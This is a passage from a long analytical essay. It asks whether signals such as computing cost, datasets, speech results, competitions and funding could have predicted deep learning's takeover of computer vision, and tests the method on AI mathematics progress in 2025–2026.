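HNC and Nestor, two of the best-known start-ups, ended very differently. HNC gave up selling general-purpose "neurocomputers" and built a neural network program that banks used to detect credit card fraud. It went public in 1995 and merged with the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac in 2002. Nestor eventually moved into cameras that catch drivers running red lights, and went into receivership in 2009. HNC's success meant little for computer vision, because a card transaction is a short list of numbers that people already know to be relevant.

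Intel also developed two neural network chips, and the start-up Adaptive Solutions developed another. DARPA invested in and guided both efforts, but ordinary processors soon overtook the chips. Alspector and Dietterich describe "a bit of a downturn" in DARPA's neural network funding from about 1996, when its eight-year programme ended, to 2009. At the 1995 checkpoint, DARPA was still funding neural networks and analysts were still forecasting rapid growth.

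### Interns and small teams, 2009 to 2011

Companies' renewed interest began with the speech results, on a very small scale. Li Deng, a speech researcher at Microsoft, brought Hinton to its research laboratory in 2009 to work on speech. Hinton's students followed as interns. George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed worked at Microsoft, Mohamed also went to IBM, and Navdeep Jaitly took the method to Google in 2011.

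A few student internships cost a large company less than one senior engineer. But the interns worked with established speech groups on recognisers those groups had spent years tuning, and when neural networks did better, the groups kept working on the networks.

Andrew Ng of Stanford University and the Google engineers Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado also started a more general deep learning project at Google in 2011. Outsiders heard little about it until June 2012, when it became known for a network that learned to detect faces from 10 million unlabelled images, so this result is late evidence. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) report in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* that they used 1,000 computers for three days, which suggests that Google was by then prepared to spend a lot on the idea.

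DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, does not belong on a list of early signs, though it is an obvious candidate. It had investors by 2011, but it published almost nothing, and its main interest was programs that learn to act, for example by playing games. Even someone who knew all about DeepMind in 2011 would have learned only that a few rich people believed in ambitious artificial intelligence, and other companies with quite different methods had such backers too.

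### DARPA's second programme

DARPA returned to neural networks at about the same time. Alspector and Dietterich date the start of its Deep Learning programme to 2009, while DARPA's *Deep Learning* (2020) gives 2010, probably because the agency announced its plans in 2009 and awarded contracts in 2010.

The announcement was public, and at least one journalist mocked it. The Register's *DARPA AI will trawl petabytes of UAV vid for enemy cows* (2009) calls DARPA an agency of "tech-tomfoolery" and jokes that the Pentagon was fighting a war on livestock. The joke came from DARPA's example. A "shallow" method, such as a support vector machine or a two-layer network, needs a large set of labelled pictures to learn to recognise horses, and has to start almost from scratch if the task changes to cows. A deeper network might learn an intermediate idea, such as a furry animal with four legs, and then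 need far fewer pictures of cows.

More than three years before AlexNet, DARPA gave a reason to expect that what a network learned on one task would help with another. This was the best clue in the funding record that neural networks might spread across computer vision, not just win one contest. Girshick and colleagues later confirmed this transfer between tasks on PASCAL.

It was only an aim in 2009, however, and DARPA expected to achieve it by having networks learn from huge amounts of unlabelled drone video, because labelling was expensive. AlexNet instead learned from labelled photographs. Someone who relied on DARPA's reasoning would have watched for a breakthrough in learning without labels, and might have paid little attention to ImageNet.

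In a 2020 account, DARPA said the programme had produced some good work before the cut-off date, including an algorithm for analysing both images and sentences. The paper on the algorithm won an award at a major machine learning conference in 2011. By the time DARPA wrote the account, it had good reason to emphasise its early support for deep learning.

The programme was small. For the 2010 fiscal year, DARPA lists two awards under the name "Deep Learning", totalling about $1.4 million: $963,042 to the company Net-Scale Technologies and $423,917 to Stanford University. DARPA may have recorded other spending on the programme elsewhere, but even ten times this total would only match the lower estimate of its spending on neural networks in 1989, when a dollar bought considerably more.

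Other kinds of machine learning received much more. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) lists $17.4 million in the same year for a program meant to act as a personal assistant, and another $17.4 million for machines that read text. Ranking approaches by DARPA's spending would not have helped a forecaster predict AlexNet. The forecaster would have bet on the personal assistant, which was a reasonable bet because that research led to the start-up behind Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

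Public money also came from Canada, where the research institute CIFAR had supported a programme led by Hinton since 2004. The programme kept the small groups around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio in contact while neural networks were unfashionable. That may have contributed a lot to the breakthrough, but the programme was a weak signal because it had looked much the same for seven years.

### The louder revival was the one that failed

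| | Late 1980s | Early to mid-1990s | 2009 to 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 100, rising to about 300 vendors | Many of the same firms, with mixed success | Speech groups at three large firms, and a few start-ups |
| DARPA funding | $14–23 million a year at first | Continued until about 1996 | At least $1.4 million in 2010 |
| Expected growth | A programme of about $400 million | 46% a year until 1998 | No comparable forecast |
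| Publicity | Mostly enthusiastic, in popular magazines | Less, mainly in the business press | Little, and some of it mocking |
| Recruitment | About 1,000 new researchers in two years | Ordinary university courses | A handful of students working with companies |

The late-1980s revival was far larger, by every rough measure, than the work that led to AlexNet. An observer who relied on a boom in companies and funding as the signal would have predicted a breakthrough in 1989 and missed the one in 2012. Taken at face value, this gives the signal a likelihood ratio below one, so a boom should have made a breakthrough seem less likely.

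The amount of money in a field probably reflects mostly its reputation. In 1988 neural networks were new to most investors, and conventional artificial intelligence had disappointed them. By 2010 the people who controlled budgets could remember neural networks disappointing them too. The lack of money in 2011 was largely an effect of that earlier failure, so it was hardly evidence about whether the method would work on photographs. Nor can we conclude that heavy investment is a sign of failure, because there is only one success to compare, and many technologies have attracted a rush of investors and then worked.

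This also means that a small investment in 2010 could be more informative than a large one in 1988. In 1988 a company could start a neural network project because its competitors had one. Neural networks were out of fashion in 2009, so Microsoft's speech researchers were more likely to be working on them because they had seen something they found convincing. A forecaster could have worked this out at the time. But every large laboratory has a few unfashionable projects, and some of them are simply bad.

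### Selling a promise or replacing a part

The kind of investment separates the periods better than the amount does. A start-up that sold boards for simulating neural networks could make money as long as customers hoped the networks would be useful, so its investors were relying on that expectation. Speech groups had a clear test for a neural network because they already had a working Gaussian mixture, and a network that made more mistakes was no use to them.

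The second kind of investment also occurred in an earlier revival that failed. The Bell Labs cheque reader had to work well enough for NCR to sell it, and HNC's fraud program had to work well enough for a bank to use it. Both passed the kind of test that the speech groups set, but neural networks still lost ground in research. Anyone who had treated adoption by a product team as a sign that neural networks would soon take over vision would have had at least one false alarm by 1996.

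It was rather unusual for three large companies to try the same unfashionable method on the same kind of component, and the 1990s seem to have had nothing quite like it. But all three had got the method from Hinton's group and wanted it for speech. None was publicly known to have a team replacing a working photograph recogniser with a neural network.

### What an outsider could have counted

Company counts and government programmes were easy to find in 1989 because start-ups and agencies wanted publicity. Internships were harder to notice, because no one announces that a student is spending the summer at Microsoft. A small team inside Google also has no reason to tell competitors what it is doing.

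The best public sign was the author lists on scientific papers. By 2011 a careful reader could have seen that students from Toronto were publishing with researchers at Microsoft and IBM. But the reader would have needed to know which students to look for, and papers usually appear months after the work. The papers also reported the results, so someone who had read them would have learned little more from seeing where the authors worked.

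Data on researchers who later left universities for industry don't fill the gap, because most of that movement was a response to AlexNet. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company after their win, and Google bought it in March 2013. Facebook hired LeCun that December, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Studies that track researchers through the affiliations on their papers can also date moves too late. Someone who joined a company in late 2011 might not publish under its name until 2012 or 2013, and would then appear to have moved because of AlexNet.

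## What did informed people expect before the result?

A signal improves a forecast only if it adds something to what people already believe. If most vision researchers had already expected neural networks to win, a traffic sign contest in 2011 would have changed the forecast little. If they had studied GPUs and large datasets carefully and still expected no breakthrough, an outsider would have needed a good reason to disagree. Statements from before October 2012 are the best evidence of what people believed, but there are few, and hardly any give a probability.

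### The bets at Bell Labs

In 1995 Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik, two researchers at Bell Labs, disagreed about large neural networks and put their bets in writing. Jackel headed the group in which LeCun had built his digit readers, and Vapnik was the leading advocate of support vector machines. Hinton describes the written bets in *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his 2012 online course.

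Jackel bet that by 2000 people would know the exact conditions and mathematical limits that explained why large networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they would not, though he would still win if he found the explanation himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

One prediction was that a satisfactory theory of neural networks would appear by 2000, and another was that people would have stopped using them by 2005. Hinton considers both wrong, since no such theory had appeared by 2000 and people were still using the networks in 2005. LeCun, for example, had restarted his work on them in 2002.

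Jackel took it for granted that neural networks worked well and bet that their success would be explained. He could have won both bets even if the networks were never used for anything but reading cheques, because neither bet was about whether they would beat their rivals. Jackel and Vapnik worked in the same laboratory and knew the same results, but neither man bet that the method would spread without a theory, as it eventually did. A forecaster who asked both men in 1995 would have learned mainly that experts disagreed.

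In the same lecture, Hinton attributes the failure of neural networks in the 1990s to computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small. These figures fit fairly well with the growth in neural network computing per dollar from 1995 to 2011 (about 120 × 40 = 4,800 times) and in labelled images from 1989 to 2010 (173 times). But by 2012 Hinton's students were working on AlexNet, so his explanation is late evidence at best.

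### What vision researchers thought

LeCun's group unintentionally tested the opinion of vision researchers almost exactly at the cut-off date. In 2011 it submitted a paper to the vision conference CVPR on labelling every pixel of a photograph by the kind of object it belongs to. LeCun (2012), written with co-authors in Paris, appears to describe the same work, in which a convolutional network learned its features from raw pixels at several scales. LeCun recalled to Tom Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, that the dataset had only a couple of thousand images, that the results were state of the art, and that the program was fifty times as fast as its best competitor.

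By LeCun's account, all three reviews of the paper were extremely negative. Reviewers asked questions such as why anyone would learn features that engineers could build in. He thinks they objected mainly because they didn't believe a method they had never heard of could work so well. ICML, a machine learning conference, then accepted the paper.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton almost certainly describe the same rejection in the prologue they later added to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They write that the conference turned the paper down because it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They add that most vision researchers assumed a network could never learn to classify objects in natural photographs from labelled examples alone.

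The difference between these explanations would have mattered to a forecaster. If reviewers objected on principle, better scores would not have changed their minds, and neural networks might have won ImageNet and still spread slowly. If reviewers didn't believe the scores, it would have taken a public contest with hidden answers to convince them. The change in 2013 was fast, which fits disbelief better than objection on principle. However, both accounts are recollections from the side that won.

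LeCun also told Mitchell that in 2012 nobody could get a neural network paper into CVPR. That is an exaggeration, because the 2012 conference published a paper on convolutional networks by Cireşan's team. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* disputes the common claim that researchers had largely abandoned convolutional networks before AlexNet.

Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, later admitted that he had been one of the sceptics. He recalls telling Hinton that neural networks would have to succeed on the real-world datasets that vision researchers used. His doubt was sensible, because vision researchers regarded MNIST and CIFAR as toys, and years of neural network research on learning without labels had not produced much on harder benchmarks. After AlexNet provided the evidence he had asked for, Malik quickly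 acted on it, co-authoring the 2013 paper with Girshick that extended AlexNet's success to object detection.

Other researchers had older reasons for their doubts. Pascal Fua told CVPR Daily (2020) that he had started his PhD as an earlier wave of neural networks was dying. He heard that they didn't work and that he should avoid them, so he did, and he knew very little about them in 2012. Understanding AI's history of the boom describes an artificial intelligence course at Princeton in autumn 2008, where its writer got the impression from the lecture and the textbook that neural networks had become a backwater. When many people hold an opinion because their teachers held it years earlier, their agreement adds little evidence for it.

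*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) draws on interviews with three French researchers who took part in the neural network revival. One, who worked in vision, said that only about five laboratories in the world could train these networks, and that their own laboratory had tried and failed. When LeCun visited, people had to be talked into having lunch with him. He would tell them that his ten-layer network did as well as their methods. They would ask what was new about it, and he would answer that there was not enough data.

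Another interviewee recalled that advocates of support vector machines had repeated one objection for years: "It's not convex." They meant that training a neural network, unlike training a support vector machine, may not find the best solution. In a 2007 talk, LeCun replied that if experiments keep working where the theory offers no guarantee, the theory is the wrong one.

These interviews are not very accurate. The vision researcher said AlexNet had 100 million weights, when it had 60 million, and left the Tokyo team out of the list of runners-up. Even so, the point about the five laboratories was a practical reason to doubt a takeover. Most groups could not have checked LeCun's claims, and a method cannot replace its rivals across a field if only five groups can use it. To predict a takeover, a forecaster would have had to expect the skill or the software to spread.

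Opinion in machine learning was already changing. The organisers of the NIPS conference refused to host a deep learning workshop in 2007, so Hinton, LeCun and Bengio held an unofficial one with money from CIFAR, and hundreds of people came. LeCun says that around then their papers began to reach reviewers who knew something about the subject. An outsider in 2011 would therefore have heard quite different opinions of deep learning at machine learning and vision conferences.

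Even the supporters of neural networks were wrong about how they would succeed. LeCun recalls that he, Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Ng were all "obsessed" with learning from unlabelled data, which they thought very deep networks needed. AlexNet succeeded without it. Their confidence was still evidence that neural networks would work, but weaker evidence than if they had also been right about the reason.

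Little in any of these accounts suggests that the sceptics had weighed the new hardware and data and found them insufficient. They mostly cited the method's reputation, its lack of theory, or its lack of results on serious benchmarks. A forecaster could therefore have learned something from the signals that the field's opinion did not already reflect.

### Forecasts that used computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known forecast based on hardware. In a paper written in 1997, he argued that AI performance improves at the same pace as the speed of the computers researchers use. He predicted that cheap computers would be powerful enough to match the human brain in the 2020s.

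Moravec based his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain on the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Moravec (1998) explains in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS.

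The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, is the weak one. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he started from the same figure for the retina but scaled it by the number of neurons, which gave a tenth of his later estimate for the brain. If computing per dollar grows tenfold every 7.7 years, the choice of method moves the forecast by that long.

Moravec's estimates for the retina and the whole brain would have been little help to a forecaster in 2011. A GTX 280 graphics card training a neural network did very roughly 15,000 MIPS of useful arithmetic, about fifteen times his estimate for a retina but only about one seven-thousandth of his estimate for a brain. Recognising a leopard takes more computation than a retina does and less than a whole brain does, and Moravec's calculation does not narrow that range.

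Moravec was more useful on what was holding vision back. In *ripples and puddles*, he conceded that missing ideas might be the obstacle for reasoning, but called this "preposterous for sensing", because images and sounds contain far more data than computers could process. His argument is close to the "too early" view of the neural network revivals, and it covers vision. But it applied to any method that could use more computing, and he did not predict that neural networks would be the method that succeeded.

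Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, linked computing power to neural networks more directly. *halloween nightmare scenario early 2020s* (2009), a blogger's report on one of his talks, lists his assumptions for the early 2020s. These included much faster computers and powerful algorithms related to deep belief networks, which Raina and colleagues had trained on a GPU. The blogger thought the assumption about computers was uncontroversial and left readers to judge the one about algorithms.

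Legg gave more detail at the end of 2009 in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He noted that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could do about 10¹³ operations a second, and that a recent paper had reported a roughly 100-fold speed-up for large deep belief networks. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was how to find the right algorithms. He guessed that within ten years deep belief networks and several other methods would lead to something that could do the job of the brain's cortex. He thought roughly human-level artificial intelligence was most likely to arrive in 2025, with a mean estimate of 2028 and a 90% chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036.

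Carl Shulman objected in the comments that other people with similar knowledge, including Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, disagreed with Legg. He said Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before assigning a 90% probability to an 18-year window. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and computing trends, and that the ones he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample. Anyone betting against the vision researchers in 2011 would have faced the same objection.

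On 31 December 2011, Legg left his dates unchanged and predicted that the next eight years would bring an impressive early system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. This is the closest thing to a dated forecast of learned vision, but he did not say that learning would beat hand-designed features, and it is unclear what counts as "basic".

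Surveys did not fill the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page* describes a survey that Baum conducted with Ben and Ted Goertzel of experts at a 2009 conference on human-level artificial intelligence. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Elhefnawy, 2010) reports that 21 people answered and that 15 of them expected a computer to pass the Turing test, or pass for a human in conversation, by the 2040s. The survey also asked about matching a third-grade schoolchild's abilities, doing Nobel-quality research and reaching superhuman intelligence. None of the milestones concerned the methods that vision researchers would be using in 2016.

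The GPU papers were more specific about neural networks but less specific about dates.

| Who | When | What they expected | By when | Did it concern vision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackel | 1995 | A theory of why large networks work | 2000 | No |
| Vapnik | 1995 | Nobody using large networks trained with backpropagation | 2005 | Only by implication |
| Moravec | 1997 | Cheap hardware to match the brain | 2020s | As a yardstick |
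| Steinkraus and colleagues | 2005 | A growing speed advantage for GPUs | Every new generation | No |
| Scherer and Behnke | 2009 | Convolutional networks applied to large sets of natural images | No date | Yes |
| Legg | 2009 | Deep belief networks and other methods doing the job of the cortex | About 2019 | Partly |
| Legg | 2011 | A system with basic learned vision and other abilities | End of 2019 | Partly |

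None of the forecasters discussed here predicted that neural networks would displace hand-designed features in vision within a few years. Scherer and Behnke came closest, but they did not predict that the networks would win. Most of the people who gave dates forecast human-level intelligence directly from computing power.

### A starting probability

The combined test needs an estimate of the probability that deep learning would take over computer vision by the end of 2016, from the viewpoint of an outsider who knew the history and the experts' opinions but had not yet examined the five signals. Nobody is known to have written down such an estimate, so the best option is to try a few rough methods and see whether they agree.

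One way to estimate the chance that neural networks would take over vision in the next five years is to use their past record. They had not done so in any of the five five-year periods from 1987 to 2011. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from few cases, therefore gives (0 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 14%. This is probably too high, because the formula starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, and it is rare for one method to take over a field.

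Another estimate starts from how often a field changes its main approach. If this happens every 10 to 20 years on average, the chance of a change in any five years is between 22% and 39%. If neural networks, as one of several candidates, had a 10% to 25% chance of being the replacement, their chance of becoming the main approach within five years was between 2% and 10%.

One can also average the experts' forecasts. If nineteen out of twenty would have said 1% and the twentieth 50%, the average is about 3.5%. These numbers are invented, but they match the impression of a large sceptical majority and a few confident supporters.

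A probability of 3% to 10% seems reasonable, with 5% as a single estimate. An outsider had some reason to go higher than the typical vision researcher, whose doubts partly dated from the 1990s. But DARPA's panels had expected neural networks to fill only a niche even at the height of the excitement, and the networks still had no win on PASCAL or ImageNet. A jump on ImageNet alone was more likely, because a network could win that contest without changing the rest of the field.

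This range's main weakness is that it depends on choices made after the result, which someone could adjust to make the breakthrough look foreseeable or completely surprising. Giving neural networks a one-in-two chance of being the replacement doubles the top of the range to 20%, but one could argue for 1%. The experts' opinions also overlap with the signals. Hinton's group was confident in 2011 partly because of its own speech results, so a forecaster who gave much weight to that confidence and then added the speech results would count the same evidence twice.

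## How far would the signals together have moved a forecast?

An outsider who gave deep learning a 5% chance of taking over computer vision by the end of 2016 could have raised that to between 12% and 27% after checking the five signals. The range depends on only three historical cases, so counting them differently changes it a good deal.

### The five signals side by side

In 1988, 1995 and 2011, computing was getting cheaper, datasets were growing, and neural networks were doing well on speech. These loose versions of three signals held at every date, so the table uses stricter versions that could have been false.

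| Signal | 1988 | 1995 | End of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing: affordable hardware that could train a network of AlexNet's size within months | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Datasets: about a million checked photographs | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Speech: a clear win over a strong recogniser on a large task | Absent | Unclear | Present |
| Competitions: a clear win at reading images, with better than human accuracy | Unclear | Absent | Present |
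| Hiring and funding: a boom in companies, money and recruits | Present | Present | Absent |

The speech signal for 1995 is unclear because the network performed worse than SRI's full Decipher recogniser but improved Decipher's results when researchers combined the two. The competition signal for 1988 is unclear because there was no suitable contest.

### How a likelihood ratio changes a forecast

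With only three cases, estimating a signal's likelihood ratio from raw counts can make a forecaster absurdly confident. The ratio is the signal's frequency before breakthroughs divided by its frequency before false dawns. If a signal appeared before the one success and neither of the two failures, those frequencies would be 1/1 and 0/2. The ratio would then be infinite, and that signal alone would make the forecaster certain of a breakthrough.

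Laplace's rule avoids this by estimating each frequency as (count + 1) / (cases + 2), as if there had been one extra case with the signal and one without it.

| When the signal appeared | Frequency before success | Frequency before failure | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only before the success | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.7 |
| Every time | 2/3 | 3/4 | 0.9 |
| Before the success and one failure | 2/3 | 2/4 | 1.3 |
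| Only before the failures | 1/3 | 3/4 | 0.4 |

A signal that appears in every case should have a ratio of exactly one. It gets 0.9 here only because there are fewer successes than failures, and the rule pulls the smaller group's rate further towards one half.

A forecaster converts the starting probability to odds and multiplies the odds by the ratio. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. One signal seen only before the success multiplies these odds by 8/3, which gives 8 to 57, or about 12%. A second such signal, if independent of the first, raises the odds to 64 to 171, or about 27%.

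It is safer to leave hiring and funding out of the forecast by giving them a ratio of one. The forecaster in 2011 saw no boom. If a boom appeared only before the failures, then the absence of a boom appeared only before the success, and the formula gives that absence a ratio of 2.7, which would count a lack of money as evidence for success. That ratio is unreliable because the two revivals were included for being famous surges, and nobody has counted the many methods that attracted no money and then failed.

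### Signals with a common cause

Four signals remain. Without the unclear dates, speech and competitions each have a ratio of (2/3) / (1/3) = 2, while computing and datasets each have a ratio of 2.7. Multiplying all four ratios together would raise a forecast from 5% to 60%.

This is far too high, because multiplication assumes that each signal is new information to someone who already knows the others. The correct formula for two signals is

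LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B, given A)

and if B always accompanies A, the last term is one. Researchers trained both the speech networks and the traffic sign networks on graphics cards, so a forecaster who had already counted the cards should not count both results in full. Computing and datasets also had a shared background in the consumer market, through video games and cheap cameras.

A reasonable simplification groups computing and datasets as the conditions for success, and speech and competitions as results. Each pair counts as one signal with a ratio of 2.7. If the two pairs were independent, the forecast would be 27%. If good results followed automatically from the conditions, it would be 12%.

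The wins should get partial weight because they were partly new information. The networks could not have won without the graphics cards, but they could have had the cards and still lost. A rough compromise is to give the results half their normal weight, which means multiplying by the square root of 2.7, or about 1.6.

| Starting probability | Conditions only | Results at half weight | Results at full weight |
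|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 12% | 18% |
| 5% | 12% | 19% | 27% |
| 10% | 23% | 33% | 44% |

Even the most favourable combination of signals leaves the forecast probability below one half. A careful forecaster would still have expected hand-designed features to remain dominant until 2017, but would have considered the alternative several times more likely than before. A rise from 5% to 19% could have changed the decision of a student choosing a research topic, or of a company deciding whether to let one team try neural networks.

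These figures are probably somewhat too high as forecasts that neural networks would take over the whole field, because the signals were mainly evidence about whether a network could win on ImageNet.

### How stable is the result?

The next table starts from 5%, treats the conditions and the results as two independent signals, and changes one choice at a time.

| Change | Combined ratio | Forecast |
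|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 27% |
| Cut-off moved back to the end of 2009 | 2.4 | 11% |
| Strong results counted as present in 1995 | 3.6 | 16% |
| The two revivals counted as one failure | 4.0 | 17% |
| The first wave, around 1960, added as a third failure | 11.1 | 37% |
| Laplace's rule with half a case added each way instead of one | 20.3 | 52% |

By the end of 2009, the fast graphics cards and the first version of ImageNet were available, but the Switchboard and traffic sign results were still to come. A five-year forecast made then would have been less confident, but it would still have come true, because most leading vision work had switched to neural networks by the end of 2014. Moving the cut-off forward to September 2012 leaves the figure at 27%, because the late evidence belongs to pairs that the table already marks as present. A well-informed person would have become more confident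 as Google's speech results came in, but the method doesn't capture this because it records only "present" or "absent".

The interpretation of the 1995 speech result is the most doubtful. If Decipher's improvement with a neural network counts as a clear win, the earlier revival had strong results too, and the pair of results would move a forecast much less.

Adding the wave around 1960 increases confidence in the forecast for a bad reason. Frank Rosenblatt had no access to graphics cards or a million digital photographs, so his failure to produce a breakthrough is little evidence about whether those things matter. Adding enough failures from before computers were fast could make the ratio arbitrarily high.

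The last row is the most worrying, because adding half a case to each outcome is another respectable convention among statisticians and it almost doubles the forecast. With only three cases, a minor technical choice affects the forecast about as much as the evidence does.

### A loud failure and a quiet success

Two other episodes from the history of artificial intelligence help to test the signals because neither involved neural networks.

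Expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as rules, attracted a great deal of money in the 1980s. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, describes a wave of start-ups, government programmes in Japan and Britain, and heavy press coverage. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who helped found two of the companies, co-wrote a 1983 book that warned of Japan's plans and helped direct more money to the field. Lack of capital does not seem to have been a major problem for most of the firms.

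But customers used very few of the systems built in that decade. Many start-ups sold general tools and left the buyer to enter all the knowledge, which took far more work than either side had expected. The programs were also often written in Lisp, a language popular in university laboratories but rare in corporate computer departments. According to Communications of the ACM, attendance at artificial intelligence conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999. Companies went on using similar rules under the name "business logic", but the method fell far short of its promoters' hopes.

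Adding expert systems as a third failure with a boom would lower the ratio for a boom only from 0.44 to 0.42. It would change the hardware signal more. Companies such as Symbolics sold computers designed for Lisp, so buyers could get suitable hardware for expert systems, but the boom still collapsed. Counting this as a false alarm cuts the ratio for computing from 2.7 to (2/3) / (2/5), or about 1.7.

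Expert systems were probably short of knowledge rather than computing power, although Phillips also lists the cost of hardware among the industry's problems. This makes the signal harder to use, because good hardware is a warning only to someone who has correctly worked out that a lack of hardware is holding the method back.

Support vector machines, by contrast, overtook neural networks in research without anything like the start-ups and conferences of 1988. They did so without either of the conditions that mattered in 2011, since they ran on ordinary computers and suited small datasets, and they did not need a spectacular win.

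A forecaster in 1995 who waited for cheap parallel chips, a huge dataset and a record-breaking result would have missed this shift. The signals therefore indicate, at best, one kind of breakthrough, in which an old method gets the resources it needs.

Adding both episodes gives two successes and three failures. If neither expert systems nor support vector machines had the conditions or the results, each pair has a ratio of (2/4) / (1/5) = 2.5, and together they raise the forecast from 5% to 25%. If Lisp machines count as suitable hardware, the forecast rises only to 14%. This one debatable classification therefore changes the forecast more than adding both episodes does.

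### Objections to the method

The signals may be on the list only because we know how the story ended. Histories of AlexNet routinely mention graphics cards and ImageNet. The test rejected some popular candidates, including the funding boom and the loose version of the speech signal, but irrelevant signals can still pass it by chance. If 20 irrelevant signals each had an independent 50% chance of being present at each date, an average of 2.5 would be absent in 1988 and 1995 and present in 2011. Nobody knows how many candidates historians considered and dropped, which is a reason to trust the ratios less.

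The thresholds could also have been written afterwards to fit the results. "A clear win over a strong recogniser", for example, closely matches the Switchboard result. That threshold is fairly easy to defend, because strong rivals and human accuracy were both in use as standards by 1992. The dataset threshold is harder to defend, because no one had published a convincing estimate of how many photographs were enough. A slightly stricter rule for competitions would also have changed the reading, because neural networks had not won any major contest on photographs of everyday objects by the end of 2011.

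The objection that there are too few cases is harder to answer. A signal that appeared at only one of the three dates, for reasons unrelated to success, would still have a one in three chance of appearing at the successful one. A single new failure with the signal present would cut its ratio from 2.7 to 1.7. Laplace's rule reduces this problem by keeping the ratios small, but it doesn't make up for the missing evidence.

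Understanding how a method works can partly make up for having few past revivals to compare. Training AlexNet on 1995 hardware would have taken decades at the same cost, which is a reason to think the hardware mattered even without counting revivals. A forecaster could therefore justifiably give computing more weight than a signal with the same record but no known mechanism.

People also disagree about which cases are failures. Someone impressed by the cheque-reading machines might call the 1990s revival a modest success. With two successes and one failure, each pair of signals would have a ratio of only 1.5, and the forecast would be 11%. The usual classification still seems better for a forecast about research, because neural networks stayed marginal there until the 2010s. But the five-year limit in the definition of a false dawn is a convenient choice, and a twenty-year limit would make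 the 1990s revival a success.

### Research mathematics in 2025 and 2026

One way to reduce hindsight bias is to test the signals on a surge that wasn't used to choose them, such as AI's recent progress in mathematics. In 2025 and 2026, AI went from winning gold medals at a competition for school pupils to solving famous open problems.

The best record of the early stages is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of original problems by professional mathematicians. A program can check the answers automatically, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private. In July 2025 it added a harder set, Tier 4, where each problem is meant to resemble a short research project. When the original benchmark launched, the mathematician Terence Tao thought that AI might not solve its hardest problems for several years, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from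 the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

| Date | FrontierMath | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Under 2% | Not yet released |
| July 2025 | | About 5% |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | |
| May 2026 | | 48% |
| September 2026 | 94% | 97.6% |

The 48% comes from *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which reports that a Google system solved 23 of 48 problems in a test that Epoch AI ran without showing the developers the problems.

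Scores from before and after June 2026 are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems that month, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A faulty problem can make a correct solution look wrong, so the corrections probably account for part of the later rise. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

Suppose a forecaster stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2025 and asked whether AI would solve a problem as important as a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one.

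Most of the conditions seem to have been present. Companies already had enough computing power to run models that could solve 40% of FrontierMath. It is doubtful whether the dataset condition was met, because it is less clear what corresponds to a million labelled photographs. The results were clearly present. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025, which allowed a comparison with humans on new problems, and models were also improving quickly at programming.

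*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers that can be used to set a starting probability. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054, thirty years away. If the chance was the same every year, this implies a probability of 1 − 2^(−3/30), or about 7%, that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, had also put it at 7%.

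With the ratios from 2011, one signal raises the forecast from 7% to 17%, and two independent signals raise it to 35%. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 20 November, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem. The signals would have moved the forecast a long way in the right direction, but not past 50%.

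Other forecasters did no better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) both gave a median probability of about 20% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. Some of this caution came from the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and acceptance, rather than from doubts about AI. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, gave 40%, partly because the head of Google DeepMind had said a solution might be a year and a half away.

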